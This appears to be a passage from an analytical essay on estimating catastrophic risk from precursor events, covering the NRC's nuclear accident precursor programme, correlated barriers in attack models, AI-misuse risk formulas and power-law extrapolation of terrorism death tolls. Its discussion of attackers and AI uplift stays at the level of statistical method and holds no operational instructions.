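With misuse, there is also more reason than in a factory to doubt that reducing small events would reduce large ones in proportion. A lifting course happens to prevent injuries that are rarely fatal, but obstacles to attackers will tend to stop the less dangerous ones systematically. The first to give up are likely to be the least skilled and least committed, who were already the least likely to kill thousands of people.

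## Estimating how close a precursor came to catastrophe

A safety consultant who judges that a fall "could reasonably" have killed someone is guessing how likely it was to do so. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has calculated this kind of probability in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, for each event that might have led to severe damage to a reactor's core. Analysts have added up these probabilities to estimate how often such damage should occur.

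In 1978 a review committee advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse real events at nuclear power plants with the methods engineers already used for hypothetical ones (Sattison, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, 2004). The NRC's programme to do this started the following summer, shortly after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

### From an event report to a probability

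The estimates start from reports that nuclear plants must file by law whenever a safety function fails or weakens, or the plant departs from the terms of its licence. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute" because NRC inspectors work permanently at every plant and the penalties are severe. In recent years a contractor has read 300 to 400 reports annually and discarded about 85 per cent of them, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020). The contractor keeps reports of events such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system, and of anything else that the reviewer judges, from experience, could have led to core damage.

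An analyst then places each remaining event on an event tree, a diagram that starts with something going wrong and splits into a success branch and a failure branch at every safety function that should respond. Each path ends with either a safe reactor or a damaged core.

Next, the analyst gives each failure that occurred a probability of 1 and estimates how likely each safeguard that held was to fail. Suppose that a storm cuts a plant off from the grid while one of its two emergency generators is out of service. Both of these get a probability of 1. Core damage would then have required the other generator to fail (say 0.03), a pump that needs no electricity to fail (0.05), and the crew to take too long to restore power (0.2). Multiplying these gives 0.0003, the event's conditional core damage probability. A real tree may have several paths that end in core damage, and the analyst adds up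 their probabilities.

*An interpretation of accident precursor data*, an NRC paper, scores an actual failure by the probability that nobody would have recovered from it, so a failure that the crew could have reversed counts for less than 1. In the programme's first study, analysts relied on judgement rather than measurement to set the chance of repair at 0.9 if the crew could easily fix the fault from the control room, and 0.5 if somebody had to go to the equipment.

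*Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) describes the result as an estimate of the defence that remained after the event. *The fair reward problem* (2019) uses the same estimate to measure how close a miss came to catastrophe.

Some faults come to light before anything has called on the broken equipment. For these, the analyst works out how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. If λ₀ is the plant's normal rate of core damage, λ₁ is the rate with the fault present and T is the fault's duration, the increase is

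(1 − e^(−λ₁T)) − (1 − e^(−λ₀T)).

For small rates this is very nearly (λ₁ − λ₀)T. A broken pump that raises the rate from 0.00001 to 0.001 a year adds about 0.00025 if nobody notices for three months, but only about 0.000003 if somebody fixes it within a day. (The same reasoning applies to a group that builds a weapon and later loses its nerve. The longer it keeps the weapon, the more chances it has to use it.)

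An event qualifies as a precursor if the probability of core damage given the event, or the increase in that probability, is at least one in a million. It is an "important" precursor at one in 10,000 and a "significant" one at one in 1,000, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page. The minimum threshold can be higher for events that start with a reactor shutdown or similar upset, which excludes routine shutdowns.

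The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's 2020 list occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In February 2002 the plant reported that nozzles in the reactor vessel's lid had cracked and leaked, and the lid itself had corroded. Analysts also included two weaknesses found on other dates. Debris might have clogged the sump that recirculates cooling water in an emergency, and the high-pressure pumps might have deteriorated while recirculating it. The NRC estimated that these problems together created a 0.006 probability of core damage, or about one in 170.

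A leak in the lid would have mattered much less if the emergency cooling had been sound. Another NRC programme assesses one fault at a time, so it would have missed some of the danger of all these faults together.

### Adding the probabilities together

The sum of the probabilities for all precursors in a period estimates the number of damaged cores to expect over that period. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) describes how to turn this sum into a rate by dividing it by the number of reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year).

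Suppose a hypothetical reactor fleet has 1,000 reactor-years of experience. One precursor had a 0.01 probability of leading to core damage, another had 0.003, and ten more had 0.0001 each. The total is 0.01 + 0.003 + 0.001 = 0.014, or 0.000014 per reactor-year. That equals one damaged core in about 71,000 reactor-years, which is far too rare for this fleet to measure by waiting for accidents. But the worst precursor accounts for 71 per cent of the estimate, and the ten smallest together account for only 7 per cent.

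Real data can be just as lopsided. The first study, published in 1982, identified 169 precursors in about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. It estimated the rate of severe core damage at between 0.0017 and 0.0045 per reactor-year. The upper figure is the sum of the probabilities of the 52 highest-ranked events, about 1.94, divided by 432 reactor-years. Three events account for 1.64 of that sum: Three Mile Island, which the study counted as 1, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama at 0.39, and another event at 0.25. The estimate therefore rests on far less evidence than the number of precursors suggests.

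The Browns Ferry figure was also disputed. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, rescored the same fire at less than 0.004, about a hundredth of the study's figure. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, explain how similar event trees could give such different results. The study assumed that the fire had knocked out all high-pressure cooling. In fact, one small pump ran throughout, supplying about 100 gallons of water a minute. At 40 minutes after shutdown, about 218 gallons a minute would have kept the core covered. The operators could have raised the flow to about 225 by opening one valve, but they did not. How near the fire came to destroying the core depends on how likely a crew was to think of that valve, or of several other ways to get more water in.

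The disagreement extended well beyond the fire. Excluding Three Mile Island, the study's probabilities for the top 52 events add up to about 0.94, while the industry's upper limits for the events it rescored add up to about 0.03.

Basin and colleagues worked for Science Applications, the firm that had done much of the original study. They concluded that its method was reasonable for ranking events but that the overall rate was only an "indicator" and should not be relied on as an absolute estimate. This seems right to me, since two teams can disagree a hundredfold about one event and still agree that it belongs near the top of the list.

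### Objections to the sum

Adding the probabilities can count the same danger twice. Suppose a core melts only if outside power fails while the backup generator is broken. Power fails once every ten years and the generator is broken 1 per cent of the time, so the true rate of meltdowns is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year. Over 1,000 reactor-years we should expect one melted core. The record for that period will contain about 100 power failures, each scored at 0.01 because the generator might have been broken, for a total of 1. It will also contain about ten years of broken generators, with each year scored at roughly 0.1 because the power might have failed, which adds another 1 and brings the sum to 2 when it should be 1.

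Counting each actual accident as 1 inflates the total further. Wheatley and colleagues point out that the relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island might have closed, and a similar failure at another plant in 1977 had left the core intact. If near misses count as fractions because they could have ended differently, accidents should too.

Both errors push the estimate up, so statisticians have proposed other estimators. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared three of them with the simple sum, using events from 1990 to 1993. The comparison can show how much the methods disagree, but not which is most accurate, because nobody knows the true rate.

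A Bayesian analyst can avoid double counting by using precursors to update the probabilities on the event tree, instead of treating each one as a fraction of an accident. Suppose she initially estimates that backup generators fail 1 per cent of the time, and gives that estimate the same weight as one observed failure in 100 attempts. If generators then fail in 3 of 50 attempts, her estimate becomes 4 in 150, or 2.7 per cent. After updating every branch, she recalculates the rate of core damage from the whole tree.

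Each observation now counts only once. A near miss can lower the estimate because the barrier that held counts as a success, whereas in the simple sum every precursor raises the total. However, her starting beliefs strongly influence the estimate when there are few observations, and the barriers that matter most may be the ones that events have rarely tested.

Neither method helps if the tree omits the path to disaster. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that the agency's models missed 30 per cent of non-negligible US precursors between 2000 and 2010. Sattison counts 84 precursors in the programme's reports for 1990 to 1992, plus 149 potentially significant events that analysts found impractical to analyse. Missing paths make the estimate too low and double counting makes it too high, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

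The sum also describes plants as they were before operators repaired and redesigned what failed, so Basin and colleagues did not consider the 1969–1979 figure predictive. For 1980 and 1981, the estimated rate fell to 0.00016, less than a tenth of the 0.0023 that Sattison gives for the earlier period, even though the programme found 29 precursors a year, up from about 15. The later events were less dangerous on average, which a count alone would not show.

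Wheatley and colleagues applied the sum to four groups of countries and listed the contribution of the major accidents separately, which allows a rough check of how close the sum comes to the truth despite these faults. Multiplying their rates, excluding those accidents, by the years of operation gives the expected numbers below.

| Region | Damaged cores expected from precursors | Damaged cores in major accidents |
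| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1.1 | 1 (Three Mile Island) |
| Northern and western Europe, Canada | 0.6 | 0 |
| Japan, Korea, India | 0.4 | 3 (Fukushima) |
| Eastern Europe and former USSR | 1.1 | 1 (Chernobyl) |

That makes about 3.2 expected core losses against five actual ones, which is closer than the objections might suggest. The test is lenient, though, because the scores outside the United States are crude conversions from an international severity scale, and analysts did much of the scoring after they knew about the accidents. The largest error is at Fukushima, where a single earthquake and tsunami destroyed three cores.

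### From reactors to attackers

The NRC's programme does not evaluate security-related reports, so it has never scored an attempted attack. In principle, an analyst could score a plot the same way by assigning a probability of 1 to each barrier the plotters had already passed, estimating the probability that they would have passed each remaining barrier, and multiplying these probabilities.

Finding the numbers is much harder. The first NRC study could estimate how often a pump fails by counting failures in routine tests, but nobody routinely tests whether the police would catch a competent poisoner. Unlike equipment, plotters also adapt, and their failures can go unreported, so databases of plots are incomplete.

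The event tree is also less likely to be complete. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic harm from advanced AI is that analysts cannot list the events whose probabilities they would estimate. The tree omits any path that nobody has imagined. The paper proposes that some teams write detailed scenarios while insurers independently estimate the likelihood and cost of each. This would lengthen the list but could not show that it was complete.

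Published models of AI misuse mostly use one formula:

risk = number of attempts × chance of success × harm.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies it to both cyber and biological attacks. The three terms are the number of attempts per year, the chance that the whole attack succeeds, and the average harm from a successful attack. Two attempts a year, each with a 0.001 chance of killing 10,000 people, give an expected 20 deaths a year, and so do 200 attempts, each with a 0.1 chance of killing one person. Anyone interested specifically in catastrophe therefore needs the three terms as well as their product.

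These models estimate an attack's chance of success by splitting it into stages. Anterola and colleagues use six stages for a biological attack, from planning and acquisition to delivery and evading controls. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) models cybercrime against large companies using the number of criminals, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each of three successive stages, and the economic damage.

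Multiplying the stage probabilities is correct if each one refers to attackers who have passed all the earlier stages. Some stages can be passed in more than one way. If an attacker can try two independent routes, each with a 0.1 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Anterola and colleagues warn that a model that gives such a stage a single low probability will underestimate the attacker's chances.

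The number of attempts is often the weakest input. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), which scores how much a language model might help someone build a biological weapon, bases its rate of attempts on FBI data showing 30 mass murders in 2017. This assumes that would-be biological attackers are about as common as mass murderers. But few mass murderers show any interest in biology, and someone who attempted a biological attack might never have considered using a gun. The mass murder figure is therefore hardly evidence of how many people will attempt a biological attack.

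### Why cyber estimates are easier to check

Cyberattacks happen constantly, so analysts can compare estimates of them with data. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues use a much higher estimate of about $500 billion for the annual worldwide cost, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victim surveys and incident reports can narrow this wide range.

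Researchers can also measure the chance of success safely by letting AI systems attack a simulated network. In a 32-step test that Anterola and colleagues cite, none of the listed models released before April 2026 completed the whole attack. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released that month, completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. A simulated network differs from a real company with people defending it, so this 0.6 success rate is not the chance of a successful crime. But it does measure success at a complete attack, and a forecasting model that predicted failure would have been wrong.

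A checkable estimate can still be inaccurate. Anterola and colleagues chose most of their cyber inputs themselves and adjusted the attacks in their baseline until the total came to $500 billion, so the total is not evidence that its components are right. They present the inputs as placeholders for better data, which somebody could collect.

Researchers have no outcome data for sophisticated biological attacks. The number of such attacks in modern times is effectively zero, nobody has observed an attacker complete every stage, and the casualty figures are hypothetical. Experts can estimate each stage, and careful questioning can make their estimates more consistent, but there are too few past attacks to show whether those estimates are ten times too high or too low. Researchers can also test people on individual laboratory tasks or have experts grade written plans. These tests may improve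 the figures for some stages, but they don't measure whether anyone would attempt an attack, or whether the people who get past one barrier would also get past the next.

### Barriers that fail together

Whether the same people get past successive barriers can change an estimate by a large factor. Suppose three barriers remain between a group of plotters and catastrophe. A tenth of the plotters are skilled and pass each barrier with probability 0.8. The rest pass the first with probability 0.05, the second with probability 0.1 and the third with probability 0.2.

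A skilled plotter gets through all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and an unskilled one with probability 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001. The average across all plotters is 0.1 × 0.512 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 0.052.

An analyst who does not know about the two groups might instead multiply the average pass rates at the three barriers, 0.125, 0.17 and 0.26, and get about 0.0055. Each average is correct, but the result is about nine times too low.

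| Barrier | Skilled plotters | Unskilled plotters | Average of all who start | Average of those who get this far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| All three (product) | 0.512 | 0.001 | 0.0055 | 0.052 |

The shortcut fails because each barrier filters out mostly unskilled plotters, so someone who has passed one barrier is much more likely to pass the next. Skilled plotters are 10 per cent of those who start, but 64 per cent of those who pass the first barrier and 93 per cent of those who pass the second. Hardly any unskilled plotters reach the third barrier, so 0.26, which mostly reflects their pass rate, is the wrong figure to use there.

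This matters for judging how close a single plot came to catastrophe. If the police arrest someone who has just passed the first barrier, and know nothing else about him, his chance of passing the other two was about 0.42. Multiplying the average chances of passing those two barriers would give 0.044.

It also matters for judging safeguards. If a new control stopped every unskilled plotter and no skilled ones, the number of plots would fall by 90 per cent but the expected number of catastrophes by less than 2 per cent.

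The shortcut of multiplying the averages can also exaggerate how much a new tool adds to the risk. If an AI system got unskilled plotters past the first barrier as reliably as skilled ones, but helped with nothing else, the true average chance of success would rise from 0.052 to about 0.066, an increase of about a quarter. The increase would be small because the later barriers would still stop nearly all the unskilled plotters. The shortcut understates the original chance as 0.0055 and shows it rising to about 0.035, more than sixfold.

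Skill is only one reason barriers fail together. At Browns Ferry, one fire disabled several cooling systems that were supposed to back each other up. A plotter may get training, materials and a warning about inspections from a single friend inside a laboratory. An underfunded agency may neglect both licensing and enforcement.

Published models vary in how well they handle this. Anterola and colleagues ignore correlation between stages in their cyber model and do not vary stage probabilities by attacker type. Their biological model separates attackers by skill level, which would remove most of the error in the example above, although they say it remains disputed whether experts' estimates capture the dependence. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) leaves explicit modelling of dependence between attack steps to future work.

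Dependence between barriers can also work against the attacker. A large group may have more expertise than a lone plotter but also more members who might talk to the police. If the plots most likely to overcome the technical barriers are also the easiest to infiltrate, multiplying average pass rates will overstate the danger. An analyst can tell whether multiplying overstates or understates the danger only by following the same plots through several barriers, because separate pass rates don't show how the barriers are related.

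## Extrapolating from the sizes of past attacks

Scoring a plot barrier by barrier requires probabilities that nobody has measured for the worst attacks. Some statisticians have tried to extrapolate from small attacks to large ones without modelling barriers. They fit a curve to the death tolls of past attacks and extend it to tolls that no attack has reached.

### Power laws

Unlike human height and many other quantities, death tolls from terrorism can be very far from their average. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) illustrates the difference using Americans' heights. If these kept roughly their real average but followed a power law, nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

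In a power law, multiplying the size by some factor always divides the frequency by the same amount. If attacks that kill at least 100 people are 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 10, then attacks that kill at least 1,000 are 25 times rarer again. The exponent, α, sets how steeply the frequency falls. Real data usually follow a power law only above some minimum size, m. Among attacks at least that large, the share that kill x people or more is

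(m/x)^(α − 1).

With m = 10 and α = 2.4, the share that kill at least 100 is 0.1^1.4, or about 0.04, which is the one in 25 above. A higher α makes very large attacks rarer.

Clauset and colleagues fitted this curve to 9,101 deadly attacks between 1968 and mid-2006. The average attack killed about four people, and the largest killed 2,749. Above 12 deaths, the tolls closely followed a power law with an exponent of 2.38. They concluded that "there is no fundamental difference between small and large events", at least statistically, though they allowed that the largest attacks may be carried out differently. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) reports the same pattern within individual cities, using a different database for 2002 to 2014.

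### The odds of an attack the size of 11 September

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) examined whether the destruction of the World Trade Center in New York in 2001 was an outlier in a list of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. It was the largest attack on the list, and killed more than five times as many people as the next largest, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007. Clauset and Woodard removed it from the list and used the remaining attacks to estimate the probability of an event of that size.

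The formula above gives a simple version of their calculation. On the list, 994 attacks killed at least 10 people, and the exponent was 2.4. The chance that any one of these attacks kills 2,749 or more people is (10/2,749)^1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. The chance that at least one of the 994 does is about 32 per cent.

To allow for uncertainty in the exponent, Clauset and Woodard drew attacks at random from the real list to make 10,000 new lists, in which some attacks appeared several times and others not at all. They fitted a power law to each list and averaged the results. They also tried two other curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, which can resemble a power law over the range of the data but eventually fall faster. They could not tell from the data which of the three was right.

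| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90 per cent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power law from 10 deaths upwards | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point refitted each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

They concluded that an attack of this size was not a statistical outlier. When they repeated the power-law estimate with the Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly, they got a chance of 53 per cent, with an interval from 12 to 85 per cent.

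Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 ranged from 4 to 94 per cent, depending on the curve and on whether the world had 400, 2,000 or 10,000 deadly attacks a year. Like the accident pyramid, this method assumes that large events rise in proportion to small ones. Some evidence supports this assumption. The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of Iraq and Afghanistan, while the fraction that killed at least 10 people stayed at around 8 per cent. But Clauset and colleagues had earlier found that small attacks became more common after 1998 while major ones did not. Neither finding is conclusive, because the database began to include many more domestic attacks in 1998 and the threshold for a "major" attack in the earlier paper rose over time.

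In a comment on *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, White (2013) gave an example of how badly past rates can mislead. Assassins had killed three US presidents in the 40 years before 1902, so someone extrapolating from that period would have expected about five more such deaths in the 20th century, but there was only one.

### Refitting the same attacks

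Other commenters challenged the use of a power law. Reich and Porter (2013) used the generalized Pareto distribution, which statisticians often fit to extreme values such as floods. It includes the power law as a special case but can also fall off faster or stop at some maximum. Their estimate of the probability of an attack the size of 11 September depended heavily on which attacks they kept in the data.

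| Attacks included | Number of attacks | Estimated chance, 1968–2007 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10 deaths | 853 | 9% |
| More than 50 deaths | 102 | 1% |
| More than 100 deaths | 33 | Almost zero |

A low threshold gives the analyst plenty of data, but mostly on attacks nothing like the one in question. Raising it makes the remaining attacks more relevant but leaves very few of them. Reich and Porter acknowledged that estimates from the simple power law varied much less with the threshold.

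Mohler (2013) found a similar problem with explosives. Clauset and Woodard had given explosives a 37 per cent chance of producing an attack this large, the highest of any weapon type. Their curve fitted the mid-sized bombings well but not the 40 to 50 deadliest. When Mohler let the slope change at 80 deaths, the chance fell to about 4 per cent. However, he warned that the 43 bombings above that point might be too few to estimate a tail from.

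The published intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested Clauset and Woodard's method on simulated attacks for which they knew the true probability. In two of six set-ups, the 90 per cent intervals contained it only 64 and 71 per cent of the time.

In their reply, *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard argued that flexible curves are more likely to fit chance patterns in the data, especially when few attacks remain above the threshold. They also preferred the power law because researchers had published mechanisms that could produce one in terrorism, though nobody had established which mechanism, if any, was correct. They conceded that there is no clear statistical way to choose between curves that give different estimates.

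Thirty-three attacks are too few to show that the tail is light, and a good fit to hundreds of mid-sized attacks is weak evidence about how likely the largest ones are. If Reich and Porter's lowest estimate were correct, the attack of 11 September would have been almost impossible on the pattern of the others. That would suggest that it came from a process that can't be inferred from the rest of the data, which is a worse problem for extrapolation than an inaccurate exponent.

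### How a small error grows

The dispute so far concerns an attack about five times larger than the next largest. Catastrophic misuse could be thousands of times larger, and an error in the exponent distorts the estimate more the further the analyst extends the curve.

The table below applies the formula to attacks that kill at least 10 people. It converts the shares into average waiting times by assuming about 25 such attacks a year, the rate in Clauset and Woodard's data.

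| Exponent | Share that kill at least 10,000 | Average wait | Share that kill at least 10 million | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 | 0.00025 | 160 years | 0.000000063 | 640,000 years |
| 2.4 | 0.000063 | 640 years | 0.000000004 | 10 million years |
| 2.6 | 0.000016 | 2,500 years | 0.00000000025 | 160 million years |

Raising the exponent from 2.2 to 2.6 divides the share by (x/10)^0.4, which is about 16 at 10,000 deaths and about 250 at 10 million.

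This range of exponents is not extreme, even for curves that describe roughly the same history of terrorism. Clauset and Woodard put the exponent at 2.4, give or take 0.1, but when they let the curve's starting point vary, 15 per cent of their refitted curves had exponents averaging 2.21. The best single fit to the Global Terrorism Database had an exponent of 2.91, for attacks that killed at least 39 people.

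The waiting times also assume that the power law holds up to 10 million deaths. That is 20,000 times the death toll at Sinjar, the largest attack left in the data after Clauset and Woodard removed 11 September. The middle row therefore doesn't establish that such an attack happens once in 10 million years.

### Different processes at different sizes

The most serious objection is that the curve assumes the same process produces attacks of every size. Reich and Porter question whether there are really "853 events that are comparable to 9/11." They compare attacks to rainfall in the southern United States, where thunderstorms cause most rain but tropical storms cause most of the extremes, so records of ordinary thunderstorms are a poor guide to extreme rainfall.

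An attacker using poison has to expose more people to harm more people, whereas a contagious pathogen passes from one victim to the next. The death toll from a pathogen depends on how easily it spreads, how deadly it is and how well governments respond, and data on past poisonings contain no information about any of these.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose that conventional attacks follow the middle row of the table exactly, so that one kills 10 million people every 10 million years. Suppose also that somebody releases a contagious pathogen once every 1,000 years on average, and that one release in ten kills at least 10 million. Pathogens would then cause a catastrophe of this size every 10,000 years, a thousand times more often than the curve predicts. The chance that 40 years of records contained no release would still be 96 per cent, so the curve could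 fit the records perfectly despite this error.

Defenders of extrapolation often point to earthquakes. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) notes that seismologists study large earthquakes through small ones, since both follow the same power law. It adds that essentially the same physical process causes both. Seismologists have evidence for this besides the shape of the size distribution, whereas in terrorism that shape is most of the evidence for a single process. A mixture of several processes can also produce a smooth curve.

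There are signs of such a mixture. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) reports that the power law holds within categories of weapon, with a different exponent for each, but not within geographic regions or types of tactic. Other causes of mass death have different exponents, which *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) puts at about 1.5 to 1.6 for wars, 1.5 for earthquakes and 1.8 for miscellaneous accidents.

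Researchers also disagree about the tail of the distribution of deaths in natural epidemics, so these epidemics may not be a better guide to the harm a contagious weapon could cause. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) disputes an earlier claim that the tail is extremely heavy, because the fitted exponent keeps rising as the analyst focuses on larger epidemics. This would not generally happen if the distribution followed a true power law.

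### Separate curves for separate weapons

One response is a mixture model, which fits a separate curve to each kind of attack and combines them. Clauset and Woodard did this for six weapon categories. The combined chance that an attack the size of 11 September would occur between 1968 and 2007 rose to 56 per cent, with explosives contributing most. The chance of one involving chemical or biological weapons was only 2.3 per cent, because attacks with those weapons were rare at every size.

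This assumes that the categories separate the processes that matter, that each has enough attacks to fit a curve, and that the mix of weapons stays the same. At least the second assumption fails for chemical and biological attacks. In 2007, Clauset and colleagues had only 19 of these to fit and had to count the injured as well as the dead. They got an exponent of 1.5, with a standard error of 0.2, and warned that the largest figure, for the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, was too high. No curve can be fitted to a category with no attacks, such as deliberately caused pandemics.

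Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, nevertheless extended a curve with the same exponent to attacks that kill 5 billion people, which they called a "naive power law extrapolation". The share of attacks that large is (1/5,000,000,000)^0.5, or about 1 in 70,000. They assumed one attack a year and a 10 per cent chance that one that large would lead to extinction, which gives an annual extinction risk of about 1 in 700,000.

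If the exponent moves by one standard error in either direction, the share of attacks that kill 5 billion ranges from about 1 in 800 to 1 in 6 million. The assumed rate of one attack a year also fits the curve poorly, because the curve starts at one casualty and many of the incidents behind that rate were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. Millett and Snyder-Beattie stressed that their estimates were rough first guesses, good only for comparing orders of magnitude.

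### Limits on the death toll

With an exponent of 2 or less, a power law has an infinite average, which is absurd for deaths. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, met this problem with 565 armed conflicts from the past 2,000 years. They solved it by building in a maximum, H, equal to the world's population. If y is the number of deaths, they replace it with approximately

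z = −H × ln(1 − y/H),

which is almost equal to y for small conflicts but goes to infinity as y approaches H. They fit the tail to z, which has no maximum, and then convert the result back. The average conflict came out at least 1.5 times as deadly as the average in the data, because the record is too short to contain the worst cases.

This limit makes the average finite but hardly affects the probabilities discussed here. With a population of 7.2 billion, 10 million deaths become 10.007 million on the new scale. Even for the 5 billion deaths that Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider, the limit would lower the estimate by only about a quarter.

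Limits on how many people particular weapons can kill would matter much more. Mohler pointed out that a single power law implies that attacks with knives or guns could kill 10,000 or even 100,000 people. If an analyst decides that no conventional attack can kill more than 10,000, the estimated risk of 10 million deaths comes entirely from other weapons. Data on past attacks can't supply these limits, so analysts have to work them out from how each weapon kills and how many people it could reach.

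### Expert judgement for the far end

Analysts can also use the curve for attack sizes within the historical range and ask experts about larger attacks. This assumes the experts know something that isn't in the record and can express it as a probability.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie give two such estimates alongside their power law. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median participant gave a 2 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. The other estimate starts from a published assessment of how often research on dangerous pathogens might cause a pandemic by accident. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled that rate to include deliberate misuse, multiplied it by four to include research outside the United States, and assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction, a figure they called "somewhat arbitrary".

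Over a century, the survey implies a risk of about 1 in 50, the power law for terrorism about 1 in 7,000, and the pathogen estimate between 1 in 12,500 and 1 in 625,000. The highest figure is more than 12,000 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered the survey highly subjective and unreliable, partly because nobody had tested how well the participants judged probabilities. Experts might disagree less about the risk of 10 million deaths, which is easier to judge than the risk of extinction.

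Experts can at least consider changes that a curve leaves out. Kallenborn and Ackerman, who examined whether terrorists could threaten humanity's survival, observe that groups wanting to harm humanity as a whole have had ambitions far beyond their abilities. If inability kept past death tolls down, a technology that makes such groups more capable could change the tail without first changing the number of small attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie likewise regard new technology as the main source of future risk, and say their estimates from historical data don't account for it.

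Experts need evidence about failed attempts to judge how far attackers' abilities still fall short of what a catastrophic attack requires. Attack databases contain little of this evidence because they mostly omit attacks that groups cancelled or governments prevented (Gill, 2013).

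## Foiled plots and partial attempts to acquire weapons

Researchers at START, a terrorism research centre based at the University of Maryland, compiled the Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) database. It covers attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including the cancelled and prevented attacks that most databases leave out. When *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced it, the database held 517 events from 1990 to 2017. The perpetrators used an agent in 224 of them.

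### What counts as an event

The database includes only deliberate events that involve violence, or a plan or threat of it. The people responsible must be acting independently of any government, and there must be some sign of an ideological motive. START's researchers use only public sources.

START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* lists attacks, failed attempts to use an agent, plots and "proto-plots". The threshold for the early stages is very low. In Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci's *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (2014), a group that merely discussed getting or using a CBRN weapon counts as plotting.

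The number of events depends heavily on the threshold for counting them. For the United States between 1990 and 2013, Ackerman and colleagues counted 47 events in which somebody used an agent. Including cases of possession without use raises the total to 53, and also including plots, failed attempts to get material and mere talk raises it to 88.

START has since extended the database. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports 593 events in 65 countries from 1990 to mid-2024, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. Because the 284 include attempts, they may not be comparable with the earlier 224. The database now has 125 American events, of which 49 are attacks. Between the two editions, the number of American events rose by 42 per cent, but the number of American attacks rose by only 4 per cent. Some of the added plots are older cases that START had missed and later searched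 for.

Biological weapons also look more prominent in a count that includes talk than in a count of attacks. They feature in 22 per cent of all events but only 10 per cent of attacks. About half the chemical events reached the point of an attack or attempted attack, compared with about a fifth of the biological ones.

The rule about motive excludes some of the most harmful cases. Binder's team built a separate trial database of criminal events, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Its 71 events injured at least 3,180 people and killed 64. Over 35 years, the attacks in the main database injured at least 5,845 people. There is little reason to exclude criminal poisonings when assessing whether a poisoner could kill thousands.

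### Hundreds of precursors and no catastrophe

Chemical, biological and radiological agents killed 546 people that START knows of across the 284 attacks in the main database. At least 65 of the attacks killed somebody, but none killed thousands. (Binder gives the share of fatal attacks as 31.3 per cent, but 65 of 284 is 23 per cent.)

This record puts an upper limit on the average chance that an event becomes a catastrophe, but the limit is too high to be useful. By a statistical rule of thumb, something that has not happened in n tries probably has a chance below 3/n on each try. For 593 events, that limit is about 1 in 200. The database gains about 17 events a year, so a chance of 1 in 200 would mean a catastrophe roughly every 12 years.

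An analyst could reach the same limit without the database, since 35 years without a catastrophe imply a rate below about 3/35 a year, or one every 12 years. The number of plots cancels out, because a longer list lowers the limit on each plot's chance of success but raises the number of plots by the same factor. Getting a lower limit requires evidence about how close the plots came to succeeding.

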